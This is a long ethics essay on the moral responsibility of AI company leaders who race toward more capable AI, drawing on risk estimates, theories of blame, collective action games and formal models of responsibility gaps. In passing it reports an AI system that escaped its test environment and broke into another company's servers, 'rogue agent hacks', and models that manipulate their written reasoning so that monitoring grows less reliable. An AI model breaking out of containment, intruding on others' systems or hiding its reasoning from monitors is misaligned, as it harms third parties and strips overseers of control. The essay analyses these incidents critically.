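# The Moral Responsibility of AI Company Leaders for Catastrophic Risk in a Competitive Race

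## The charge against AI company leaders and the terms needed to judge it

Several people who run leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they continue to build it. Whether they are morally responsible for that risk is a question in applied ethics. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction. The companies in question are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The four leaders who come up repeatedly are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk of xAI, which makes Grok.

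The problem reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, under human control. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety talking that way about the next generation of aircraft.

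The charge against AI company leaders is that they are racing, meaning that they are building more capable AI faster than they think is safe, because competitors are doing so. This definition depends on each leader's own view of what is safe, so it matters what each of them has said, and when. The leaders often answer that stopping alone would achieve little, since competitors would carry on. Umoh argues in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that a warning must at some point change what a company does.

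### What the leaders have said, and when

Amodei has given the most numbers. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI would go wrong. Later that year, he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" was 10 to 25 percent. A fuller version of that remark appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of it going "really, really well". Those figures leave no room for a middling outcome, so he was presumably speaking loosely. In June 2026 he stood by 10 to 25 percent and argued that Anthropic lowers the risk more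 than it raises it, according to the summary of Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, objects to treating such a number as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". The size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, he argues, and the right choices can make it very small. This does not retract the old estimate. Suppose that people make the right choices with probability $q$, that the risk is $r_1$ if they do and $r_2$ if they don't. The overall risk is then

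$$P = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2.$$

With made-up values of $q = 0.5$, $r_1 = 0.02$ and $r_2 = 0.38$, the total is 20 percent. So Amodei can consistently say both that catastrophe is quite likely and that careful people could mostly avoid it. But he can't also describe the risk as outside anyone's control, because on his own account people in his job help to determine it.

Musk's best-known figure dates from February 2025, when he put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20 percent, according to Pillay's 2025 TIME article *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Press accounts from September 2026 still give his range as 10 to 20 percent, with no newer date. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", Axios reported.

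Altman's public statements have shifted more. In 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also quipped before OpenAI's founding that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) republished that quip this June, but neither remark is evidence of what he thinks now. On 30 July 2026 he told TMZ that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low" and declined to give even a range (*OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026).

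Six weeks later, Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) reported him saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop. He said he did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate like a 10 percent chance of extinction, but that companies and governments should treat such a risk as intolerable. The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", everyone involved had a tremendous responsibility. "Very low" and "intolerable" are compatible, since a person can refuse to accept even a small chance of extinction, but the change of tone is striking. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that his biggest single wake-up call was an incident in which an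 OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and into another company's computers. That incident was already in the news when he said "very low". In early September he was promising Axios (2026) "much, much, much more capable models" soon.

In May 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, and Hassabis has not publicly given one, so a case against him has to rest on his having accepted that the danger is real and very large.

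These estimates are all guesses, and they measure different things. Musk's 20 percent is the chance of annihilation, Hubinger's figure is the chance of extinction within ten years, and Amodei's range covers any disaster on the scale of civilisation. Some listeners also doubt that the speakers mean what they say. Many took Hubinger's post, which appeared in the weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, for fear marketing. I think the moral question remains despite most of these problems, because hardly anyone believes that building would be acceptable at a 25 percent risk but deeply wrong at 26. A leader who sincerely believes in a risk of even a few percent has a lot to explain, and one who announces a risk without believing in it has misled the public about a threat to their lives.

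### Four meanings of "responsible"

Causal responsibility means having caused an outcome, and it carries no accusation. A driver who keeps every rule and still hits a cyclist who swerves into her path is causally responsible for the injury. If she was reading a message at the time, she is also blameworthy, because she knew the danger and could have put the phone away. Blameworthiness requires enough knowledge and control, and a person with less of either is less to blame. Role responsibility is forward-looking and comes with a job. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers even when nobody is in trouble. A person can also have a duty to compensate for harm without being to blame for it, as when parents pay for a window that their six-year-old broke, even if they did nothing wrong.

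People often switch between these meanings of "responsibility". When Hassabis said in February 2025 that there was "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading the technology, as Pillay reports, he was talking about the weight of a role. So was Altman in September 2026. A critic who quotes either remark as a confession confuses the weight of a role with blame. A defender makes the opposite mistake by pointing out that no leader has caused a catastrophe, which is true but settles only the causal question.

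The prospect of paying for damage keeps ordinary companies careful, but after human extinction no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. For the worst outcomes, moral responsibility therefore consists almost entirely of duties that apply beforehand and blame for breaching them.

### Justification and excuse

In his 1956 lecture *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who offers a justification accepts that she did the thing but denies that it was wrong, as when she smashes a car window to get a baby out of the heat. Someone who offers an excuse admits that what she did was wrong but denies that she deserves the full blame. A lorry driver who drives exhausted because his boss threatened to sack him has at best an excuse. He still shouldn't have been on the road, but the threat takes away some of the blame.

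"The race made me do it" can be a justification or an excuse. A leader who uses it as a justification claims that the race is on anyway and that taking part makes the outcome better than staying out would. Amodei takes this position, writing that Anthropic set out to leave the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. As an excuse, it means that competitors left the leader no real choice. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Pillay that AI teams had been "forced to cut corners and skip steps" to beat a rival to launch day. Toner was criticising the practice, but the word "forced" suggests that the teams had no choice, as an excuse would.

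Some remarks are hard to classify as either justifications or excuses. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Musk saying in June 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. This states a preference. To justify participating, he would have to say what good it does, and to excuse it, he would have to say what prevented him from remaining a spectator.

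If racing is justified, the leader has nothing to apologise for, and others in the same position may race too. If it is only excused, it is still wrong, governments have good reason to prevent it, and the leader should stop once the pressure to race lifts. The justification is strongest for a company with a lot of influence over how the race goes, and the excuse for a company with very little. A leader can offer the excuse as a fallback in case the justification fails, but strong evidence for one will usually weaken the other.

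### Imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it

AI company leaders may have acted wrongly even though no AI catastrophe has happened and perhaps none will. A drunk driver who, by luck, gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he passed, because he exposed them to a danger he had no right to create.

A six-chamber revolver with one round has about a 17 percent chance of firing, which is inside Amodei's range. Pointing it at a sleeping stranger and pulling the trigger once is an outrage even if the gun doesn't fire. The comparison shows why the word "gambling" caught on, though it is unfair to the leaders in some ways. The stranger gains nothing, whereas AI may bring large benefits to the people it endangers. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. The revolver's odds are also fixed,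 whereas the odds of an AI catastrophe depend on how people build AI.

A leader's estimate of the risk covers AI as a whole, across every company and country. The risk that one leader imposes is the risk with his or her company in the race minus the risk without it. If the world faces a 20 percent risk with the company and 19 percent without it, the leader has added one point, not 20. That is still an enormous addition, since one percent of eight billion people is 80 million. If the world would face 22 percent without the company, the leader has lowered the risk by two points. Nobody can measure this difference directly, and much of the disagreement about particular leaders is about whether it is positive or negative.

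Consent also matters. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient understands the odds and agrees, but nobody asked the people whom AI puts at risk. Nobody asks pedestrians about traffic either, and if every person could veto every risk, nobody could drive or fly a plane over a town. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a more workable test. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly passes this test because most people both create the danger and benefit from it, under rules that an elected legislature can change.

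It is much less clear that frontier AI passes this test. The benefits might be widely shared, but a handful of companies have made most of the decisions, and no one can opt out of extinction. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's share offering documents listed the end of humanity among the risk factors, so anyone who reads them and buys shares has in some sense accepted the risk. Everyone else bears the same risk without agreeing to it, and some have explicitly refused. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in" (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Amodei agrees that society must have a say. The objection from consent is strongest when a company sets the acceptable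 level of risk by itself, and it weakens as accountable governments take over that decision.

### Why a group can do what none of its members wants

Ten boats, each with a different owner, fish the same lake. An owner who overfishes gains 10 but does 30 in damage to the stock, shared equally among all ten owners. His own share of the damage is only 3, so he profits from overfishing whatever the others do. But if all ten overfish, each gains 10 and loses 30. This is a collective action problem: each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Scher and colleagues write that those racing toward superintelligence are stuck in one, so far as they worry about catastrophe at all. If so, a decent person might race for the same reason a decent owner might overfish. That doesn't settle whether the owner may overfish, or whether he tried to get the others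 to agree on a quota.

### The questions, in order

Someone judging a particular leader has to answer these:

1. What did the leader know, what did the leader decide, and what could the leader have changed?
2. Is the race really a collective action problem, or would rivals have slowed down too?
3. If someone else would have built the technology anyway, does that make building it less wrong?
4. May a company join the race because it is more careful than the others?
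5. If nothing justifies racing, does competitive pressure excuse it?
6. What do the standards of engineering, corporate governance and the law require of a person in this position?
7. What does a leader who can't stop the race alone still owe?

Knowledge and control come first because blame depends on them. The facts about the race come before the arguments that rely on them. For example, "someone else would do it" is a weak defense if the other developer was waiting for a reason to stop. Justification comes before excuse because a leader who acted rightly has nothing to excuse, and because readers who start with the pressure on a leader can easily sympathize without deciding whether the conduct was wrong. Professional and legal standards then provide a check that doesn't depend on the leader's own account. The remaining duties come last because they depend on the earlier answers. A leader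 with a full justification owes continued care, and one who has only an excuse also owes a serious effort to remove the pressure behind it.

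## What the leader knew, decided and could have changed

The idea that blame requires knowledge and control goes back to Aristotle, who held that people are not to blame for what they do in ignorance or under force. Chief executives usually approve budgets, set deadlines or allow launches rather than do the dangerous thing themselves, so a critic has to connect what they knew with something they decided.

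The leaders are accused of imposing a risk, so the knowledge condition doesn't require them to know that a catastrophe is coming. A drunk driver meets the same condition if he knows he is drunk, even if he doesn't know he will crash.

### What insiders said in September 2026

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on OpenAI's website on 6 September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Scaling means training with ever more computing power. His wording allows for OpenAI to continue at that speed for some time, and he did not say that it had already gone too fast. But he gave reasons that his chief executive could check. OpenAI mainly catches misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reported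 that this was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

Two days later, Hubinger estimated the risk at above 10 percent. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, in a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The estimate mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet, since Hubinger considers the current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks also wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic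 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Once a subordinate states an opinion publicly, the leader can't claim that nobody told him, though the opinion doesn't prove what the leader believes. Altman had this warning from his own chief scientist, Pachocki, and Amodei's own range for the risk starts at 10 percent. Neither Pachocki nor Hubinger works for Hassabis or Musk, but Pachocki's statement covered every lab, Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had put the risk at 20 percent.

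According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki's essay, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Pachocki objected to maximum speed, not to all training, so the new run doesn't show bad faith, but OpenAI did go on building while its chief scientist held these views.

### When the leader sincerely thinks the risk is small

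Some informed people would agree with an optimistic leader. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* disputes the optimists but acknowledges that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the rhetoric of the warnings "deranged" and says that Hubinger is really talking about an old-fashioned program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out.

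Sincere belief is not a complete defense. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubted that the ship was seaworthy, talked himself out of his doubts, and collected the insurance when it sank. Clifford thought him guilty of the deaths even though his belief was sincere, because he had no right to hold it on the evidence he had.

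Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for harm they cause through ignorance. In a 1983 paper on culpable ignorance, Holly Smith separated the earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant from the later act done in ignorance. For example, a doctor who doesn't keep up with the medical journals may harm a patient years later with a treatment he thinks is safe. Gideon Rosen has argued that such a person is to blame only if he knowingly did wrong at some point, for instance by skipping the journals when he knew he ought to read them. Others think carelessness is enough for blame.

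On the stricter view, Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI would count against him if he later stopped looking into the danger, because he would have known what he was neglecting. There is no public evidence that he did stop, and OpenAI employs many people to study the problem. On the looser view, a critic needs to show only that a reasonable person in his job would have looked harder.

OpenAI could have avoided its ignorance in the incident behind Altman's "wake-up call". Its researchers took about a week to discover that the system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. According to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Pachocki admitted that OpenAI already had suitable monitoring tools but had not applied them to this test because it had underestimated the system. OpenAI's *Pacing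 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That was a defensible priority, and the mistake looks more like negligence than like the shipowner's self-deception. It is not publicly known whether Altman had any part in it. But after this incident, no leader who followed the news could plead the same ignorance.

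Not knowing the odds, a defense Altman came close to making in September, doesn't entitle a leader to assume that the risk is low. A hunter who can't tell whether a shape in the bushes is a deer or a hiker isn't free to assume that it's a deer. Even a confident low estimate leaves a leader with a lot to answer for, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. A leader whose estimate is far lower should at least be able to say which argument convinced him.

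Excusing leaders too easily for sincere ignorance would also make Amodei the most blameworthy of the four simply because he has been the most open about numbers, and it would reward any rival who deliberately avoided asking.

### Who can stop a training run

Whether a leader has enough control depends on what he is supposed to control. Nobody runs the whole industry, but a chief executive has a great deal of power over what his own company trains and releases, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. *Anthropic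 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that AI executives increasingly describe a race they can't safely slow down on their own, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. These claims are about what would follow from a pause, and they don't show that a chief executive is unable to order one. The summer's pauses, however, were short and came just after embarrassing incidents at both companies, so the pauses are poor evidence of what a company would lose by stopping for a year.

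Several others can stop a run or a release too:

| Who | How they can stop it | What limits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder or chief executive | By ordering it | The board can replace him, and staff can leave |
| Board | By instructing or dismissing the chief executive | It relies on executives for information |
| Controlling shareholder | By replacing the directors | Many companies don't have one |
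| Cloud supplier | By cutting off computing power | Contracts, lost revenue and rival suppliers |
| Government | By law or emergency order | It needs legal authority and can't directly reach foreign labs |

OpenAI's board had the authority to fire Altman and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A leader whose staff will leave with him has more control than his contract gives him, which makes it harder for Altman in particular to claim that he has little power. Hassabis runs one part of Alphabet, and Alphabet's management can overrule him, but he could still object publicly or resign. Musk controls xAI, so hardly anyone inside it can overrule him.

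A person with a veto shares responsibility for what she lets through. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with the American rule for launching nuclear missiles, under which the president gives the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. Any one of the three can prevent the launch, so all three are responsible if it happens. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity that its monitors have flagged as a likely serious violation, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This gives those teams some power and therefore some of the responsibility.

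### The problem of many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and each can blame the others. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) applies the idea to AI models. A model's behaviour depends on the people who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles, but when it does something terrible, the public hears that it "went rogue" and those people go unmentioned. Singhal would hold them to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. A chief executive has a great deal of authority, though an engineer may know more.

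A person who did a thousandth of the work can bear more than a thousandth of the blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among those involved. If two robbers recruit a third, neither of the first two becomes less guilty. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person did, knew and could have done, and he did not accept the involvement of others as an excuse in itself.

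Other philosophers blame the company. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's internal rules for making decisions turn the acts of its employees into intentional acts of the corporation. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a related view in *Group Agency* (2011), using cases in which a group's judgment comes apart from its members' judgments. Imagine a panel that must decide whether a model is ready for release:

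| | Monitoring adequate? | Security adequate? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on monitoring and security separately and release the model when both pass, the company will release a model that two of the three members think is unready. In a real sense, the decision is the company's and not the members'. But blaming the company doesn't clear the executive who set up the procedure, or who kept it after seeing how it worked.

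Another reply relies on role responsibility, under which a ship's captain answers for a grounding that happens while she is asleep. Role responsibility ensures that someone has to answer, but it can become a ritual in which a leader "takes full responsibility" and nothing else happens. And a captain who trained a good crew and left clear orders may owe an explanation but deserve no blame. A chief executive's job includes choosing and funding the safety staff and deciding who may halt a training run, and he is blameworthy if he does these things badly. (Directors have legal duties as well.) Delegating these decisions does not remove his responsibility. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee of three. The dean remains responsible because he or she could have settled the matter alone, which no committee member can do.

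### Two factories and a river

Computer scientists have turned the problem of many hands into mathematics. They start from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if he could have done otherwise. (Harry Frankfurt named this principle in 1969 in order to argue against it.) Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, interpret "could have done otherwise" strictly. Agent $i$ is responsible for a harm when the harm occurred and $i$ had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did:

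$$R_i = \text{harm} \;\wedge\; \exists a_i\, \forall a_{-i}\; \text{no harm}.$$

Here $a_i$ is an action open to agent $i$, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. In the main example, two factories stand on a river, and 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. Each factory dumps all its pollutant without knowing what the other will do.

| Factory A has | Factory B has | Who is responsible for the dead fish? |
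| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A, because the fish would have survived B's 10 kg |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Both, because either could have saved the fish |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Nobody, because neither could have saved the fish alone |

In the last row, both factories poisoned the river and neither is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. This case resembles an AI race in which two or more companies could each cause the catastrophe alone.

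Jiang and Naumov's repair begins by putting the decisions in order. Suppose A chooses first and B can see what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B could have saved the fish and is responsible. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and there is still a gap. But A could have prevented the gap by holding back, because B would then have been responsible for any later death. A therefore has second-order responsibility, meaning it is responsible for nobody being responsible. With three such factories, a third order may be necessary. They prove that $n$ agents who each act once, in a fixed order, never need more than $n$ orders. The idea is that the last agent could not have prevented a gap that remains after the first order, the last two could not have prevented one that remains after the second, and so on until no agents are left.

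This repair doesn't fit AI companies well, because they act repeatedly, often at the same time and in secret. It also implies that once A has dumped, B can add another 20 kilograms without being responsible at any order. Earlier AI companies had not made a catastrophe certain, but if they had, the same reasoning would clear companies that joined the race late, such as Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023, of all responsibility.

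The more serious omission is probability. Suppose that each of $n$ companies independently has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe. If one withdraws, the total risk falls by

$$\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]-\bigl[1-(1-p)^{n-1}\bigr] = p(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With two companies and $p = 0.1$, the total risk is 19 percent, and it drops to 10 percent if one of them leaves. Neither can guarantee safety by leaving, so by the strict definition neither would be responsible for a catastrophe, even though each adds nine percentage points to the risk. With six companies, each still adds about six points. These numbers are invented and leave out the possibility that someone else takes over the departing company's work, which is a separate dispute.

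Other definitions do somewhat better. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses a clemency board and a governor who must both agree to spare a prisoner. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed his survival, but both are responsible under a "seeing-to-it" definition because each refusal was enough to ensure his death. That definition still requires an action to make the harm certain, and racing doesn't make a catastrophe certain. Some earlier researchers asked instead whether someone failed to take the action that was most effective in preventing the harm. This test suits a leader who could only have reduced the risk.

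Whether there is a responsibility gap also depends on the outcome in question. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see the earlier moves, a decision procedure has no gap exactly when every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent could decide the outcome either way. Nobody has that power over the whole AI industry, but someone inside a company usually has it over what that company does. It may therefore be impossible to name one person responsible for a catastrophe that several companies could have caused, but easy to name the person who let a particular model train without adequate monitoring.

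Naumov and Tao also discuss a knowledge condition, under which an agent is to blame only if he knew which action would have prevented the outcome. A man who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one, but he isn't to blame, because he couldn't tell them apart. No AI leader knows how to make superintelligence safe, but each knows how to stop his own company from trying to build it, at least while he is in charge.

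### Whom experts hold responsible

Experts on AI risk don't seem to think that responsibility requires a guarantee. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 of them from 37 countries in a Delphi study, where participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants considered 24 risks in the areas they knew about and rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

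Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data received comparatively low ratings, even though a cloud supplier can stop a training run. On average, the experts gave competition among developers and states, one of the 24 risks, a 16.6 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed, and about 7 percent if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far smaller than a civilisation-scale disaster.

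Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and they asked who should deal with each risk, so the ratings are closer to role responsibility and don't assign blame. They also asked about kinds of organisation, not chief executives. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Much of the disagreement about responsibility was about values, so more data wouldn't resolve it. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and none of them ends up with it. They would leave primary responsibility with developers and governments and treat everyone else as a further layer of defense.

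## Whether the race is really a collective action problem

People who say that AI companies can't stop racing usually assume that the race is a collective action problem, even if they don't say so. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, wrote in 2026 that "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to", because a side that builds well-behaved superintelligence in secret wins everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break it. A philosophy teacher quoted and disagreed with both in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Ash and Aschenbrenner were writing about rival countries, but company leaders say much the same about one another.

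The companies are plainly in a hurry, but that doesn't show that their incentives force them to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they have no good reason to. A leader can cite the race as a reason for endangering other people only if the incentives really are those of a race, and the companies' behaviour alone can't establish that. Testing the claim requires estimating what a company gets from each combination of its own choice and its rival's, to see whether it has good reason to race if the rival slows down and if the rival doesn't.

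### Three games and what each asks of a leader

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. The boat owners who overfished their lake were in one. A rival's promise to slow down gives little assurance, because the rival would gain by breaking it. Penalties can help by reducing the gain from racing, so a leader who is really in this position should ask for enforceable rules.

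In an assurance game, each side prefers to slow down if it is confident that the other will too. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each will wait for the stag only if he trusts the other to wait too. The outcome is stable whether both hunt the stag or both chase rabbits. A leader in an assurance game has to find out whether rivals would slow down, and give them good reason to believe that he would. If he races without having tried, he can't say that the race trapped him. Attempts at coordination like those of 2026 are much more likely to succeed in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

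In another game, which game theorists call harmony, slowing down is best whatever the rival does. A leader in this game has no collective action problem and should slow down now. He may have good reason to want his rivals to slow down too, but he has no reason to wait for them.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms each choose Slow or Race. If there is no catastrophe, each gets 50 when they make the same choice. When only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each firm counts a catastrophe as a loss of $L$. The numbers are invented.

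| This firm | Rival | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff without catastrophe | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Slow | 5% | 50 | $47.5 - 0.05L$ |
| Race | Slow | 15% | 90 | $76.5 - 0.15L$ |
| Slow | Race | 15% | 10 | $8.5 - 0.15L$ |
| Race | Race | 20% | 50 | $40 - 0.20L$ |

Suppose the rival slows. Slowing is then better for this firm if

$$47.5 - 0.05L > 76.5 - 0.15L, \quad\text{so } L > 290.$$

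If the rival races, slowing is better if

$$8.5 - 0.15L > 40 - 0.20L, \quad\text{so } L > 630.$$

Below 290, racing always pays, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 290 and 630 each firm wants to do what the other does, which makes it an assurance game. Above 630, slowing is best regardless. Here are the expected payoffs for one value of $L$ from each range:

| | $L = 0$ | $L = 400$ | $L = 800$ |
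| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow | 47.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Race alone | 76.5 | 16.5 | −43.5 |
| Slow alone | 8.5 | −51.5 | −111.5 |
| Both race | 40 | −40 | −120 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Slowing is best regardless |

In the assurance game, how sure a firm must be that its rival will slow also depends on $L$. It must be at least 94 percent sure when $L$ is 300, about 51 percent sure when $L$ is 400, and only 5 percent sure when $L$ is 600.

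The three columns differ only in how much weight the firms give to a catastrophe. So whether a leader is in a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how much of the harm he counts. A leader who says he is in one has, in this example, valued a catastrophe at less than six times an equal share of the market. That valuation makes sense for a firm that counts only its shareholders' money, since they can't lose more than they put in, but not for someone who also counts the people who would die.

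A rough calculation shows how wide the gap is. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts the value of avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. If 50 units in the example represent a company worth $5 trillion, the lives of 340 million Americans would be worth 34,000 units. To remain in the prisoner's dilemma, a leader would have to count those lives at less than 1 percent of their value and all other lives at nothing.

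A fair critic must also count AI's public benefits. Most of them don't strengthen the case for racing, because a catastrophe would destroy them, so they belong in $L$. The exception is the harm from delay, since some patients will die waiting for a cure. Suppose the public gains an extra 100 from getting the technology sooner, provided at least one firm races and no catastrophe occurs. For a leader who counts this gain in full, slowing down when his rival does is the better choice only if $L$ is above 1,140. But if his $L$ is below about 480, he would rather have both firms race than both slow down. He may be right, but then he doesn't face a collective action problem, and he should say openly that he would race even if everyone else offered to stop.

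The 630 figure depends on an assumption that many people would dispute, which is that a second racer adds five points to the risk. If it added nothing, no value of $L$, however large, would make slowing pay against a racing rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works through a model of this kind. Winning is worth $W$, losing costs $W$, and losing control of the AI costs both sides $D$. If neither side builds, nothing happens. If either or both build, control fails with probability $q$. A side whose rival holds back should also hold back if

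$$(1-q)W - qD < 0, \quad\text{so } q > \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. Ash's view that deterrence needs odds "well north of 50%" holds only if doom is no worse than winning is good. In this model, though, a side should still build if its rival does, however bad doom is, unless doom is certain. The claim that China won't pause is important for this reason, since the severity of doom settles only what to do against a rival who might stop.

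### More firms, private motives and disagreement

Adding firms makes the prisoner's dilemma harder to escape. With five firms in the example, an equal share is only 20, so the 90 a firm gets by racing alone is more tempting, and the dilemma lasts until $L$ reaches 575. Each firm also adds less of the danger, so it has a weaker selfish reason to hold back. Suppose that four firms are racing at a total risk of 24 percent and the fifth would raise it to 25. By slowing down, the fifth could give up as much as 15 units of expected profit to remove one percentage point of risk, which is worthwhile for it only if $L$ is above 1,500.

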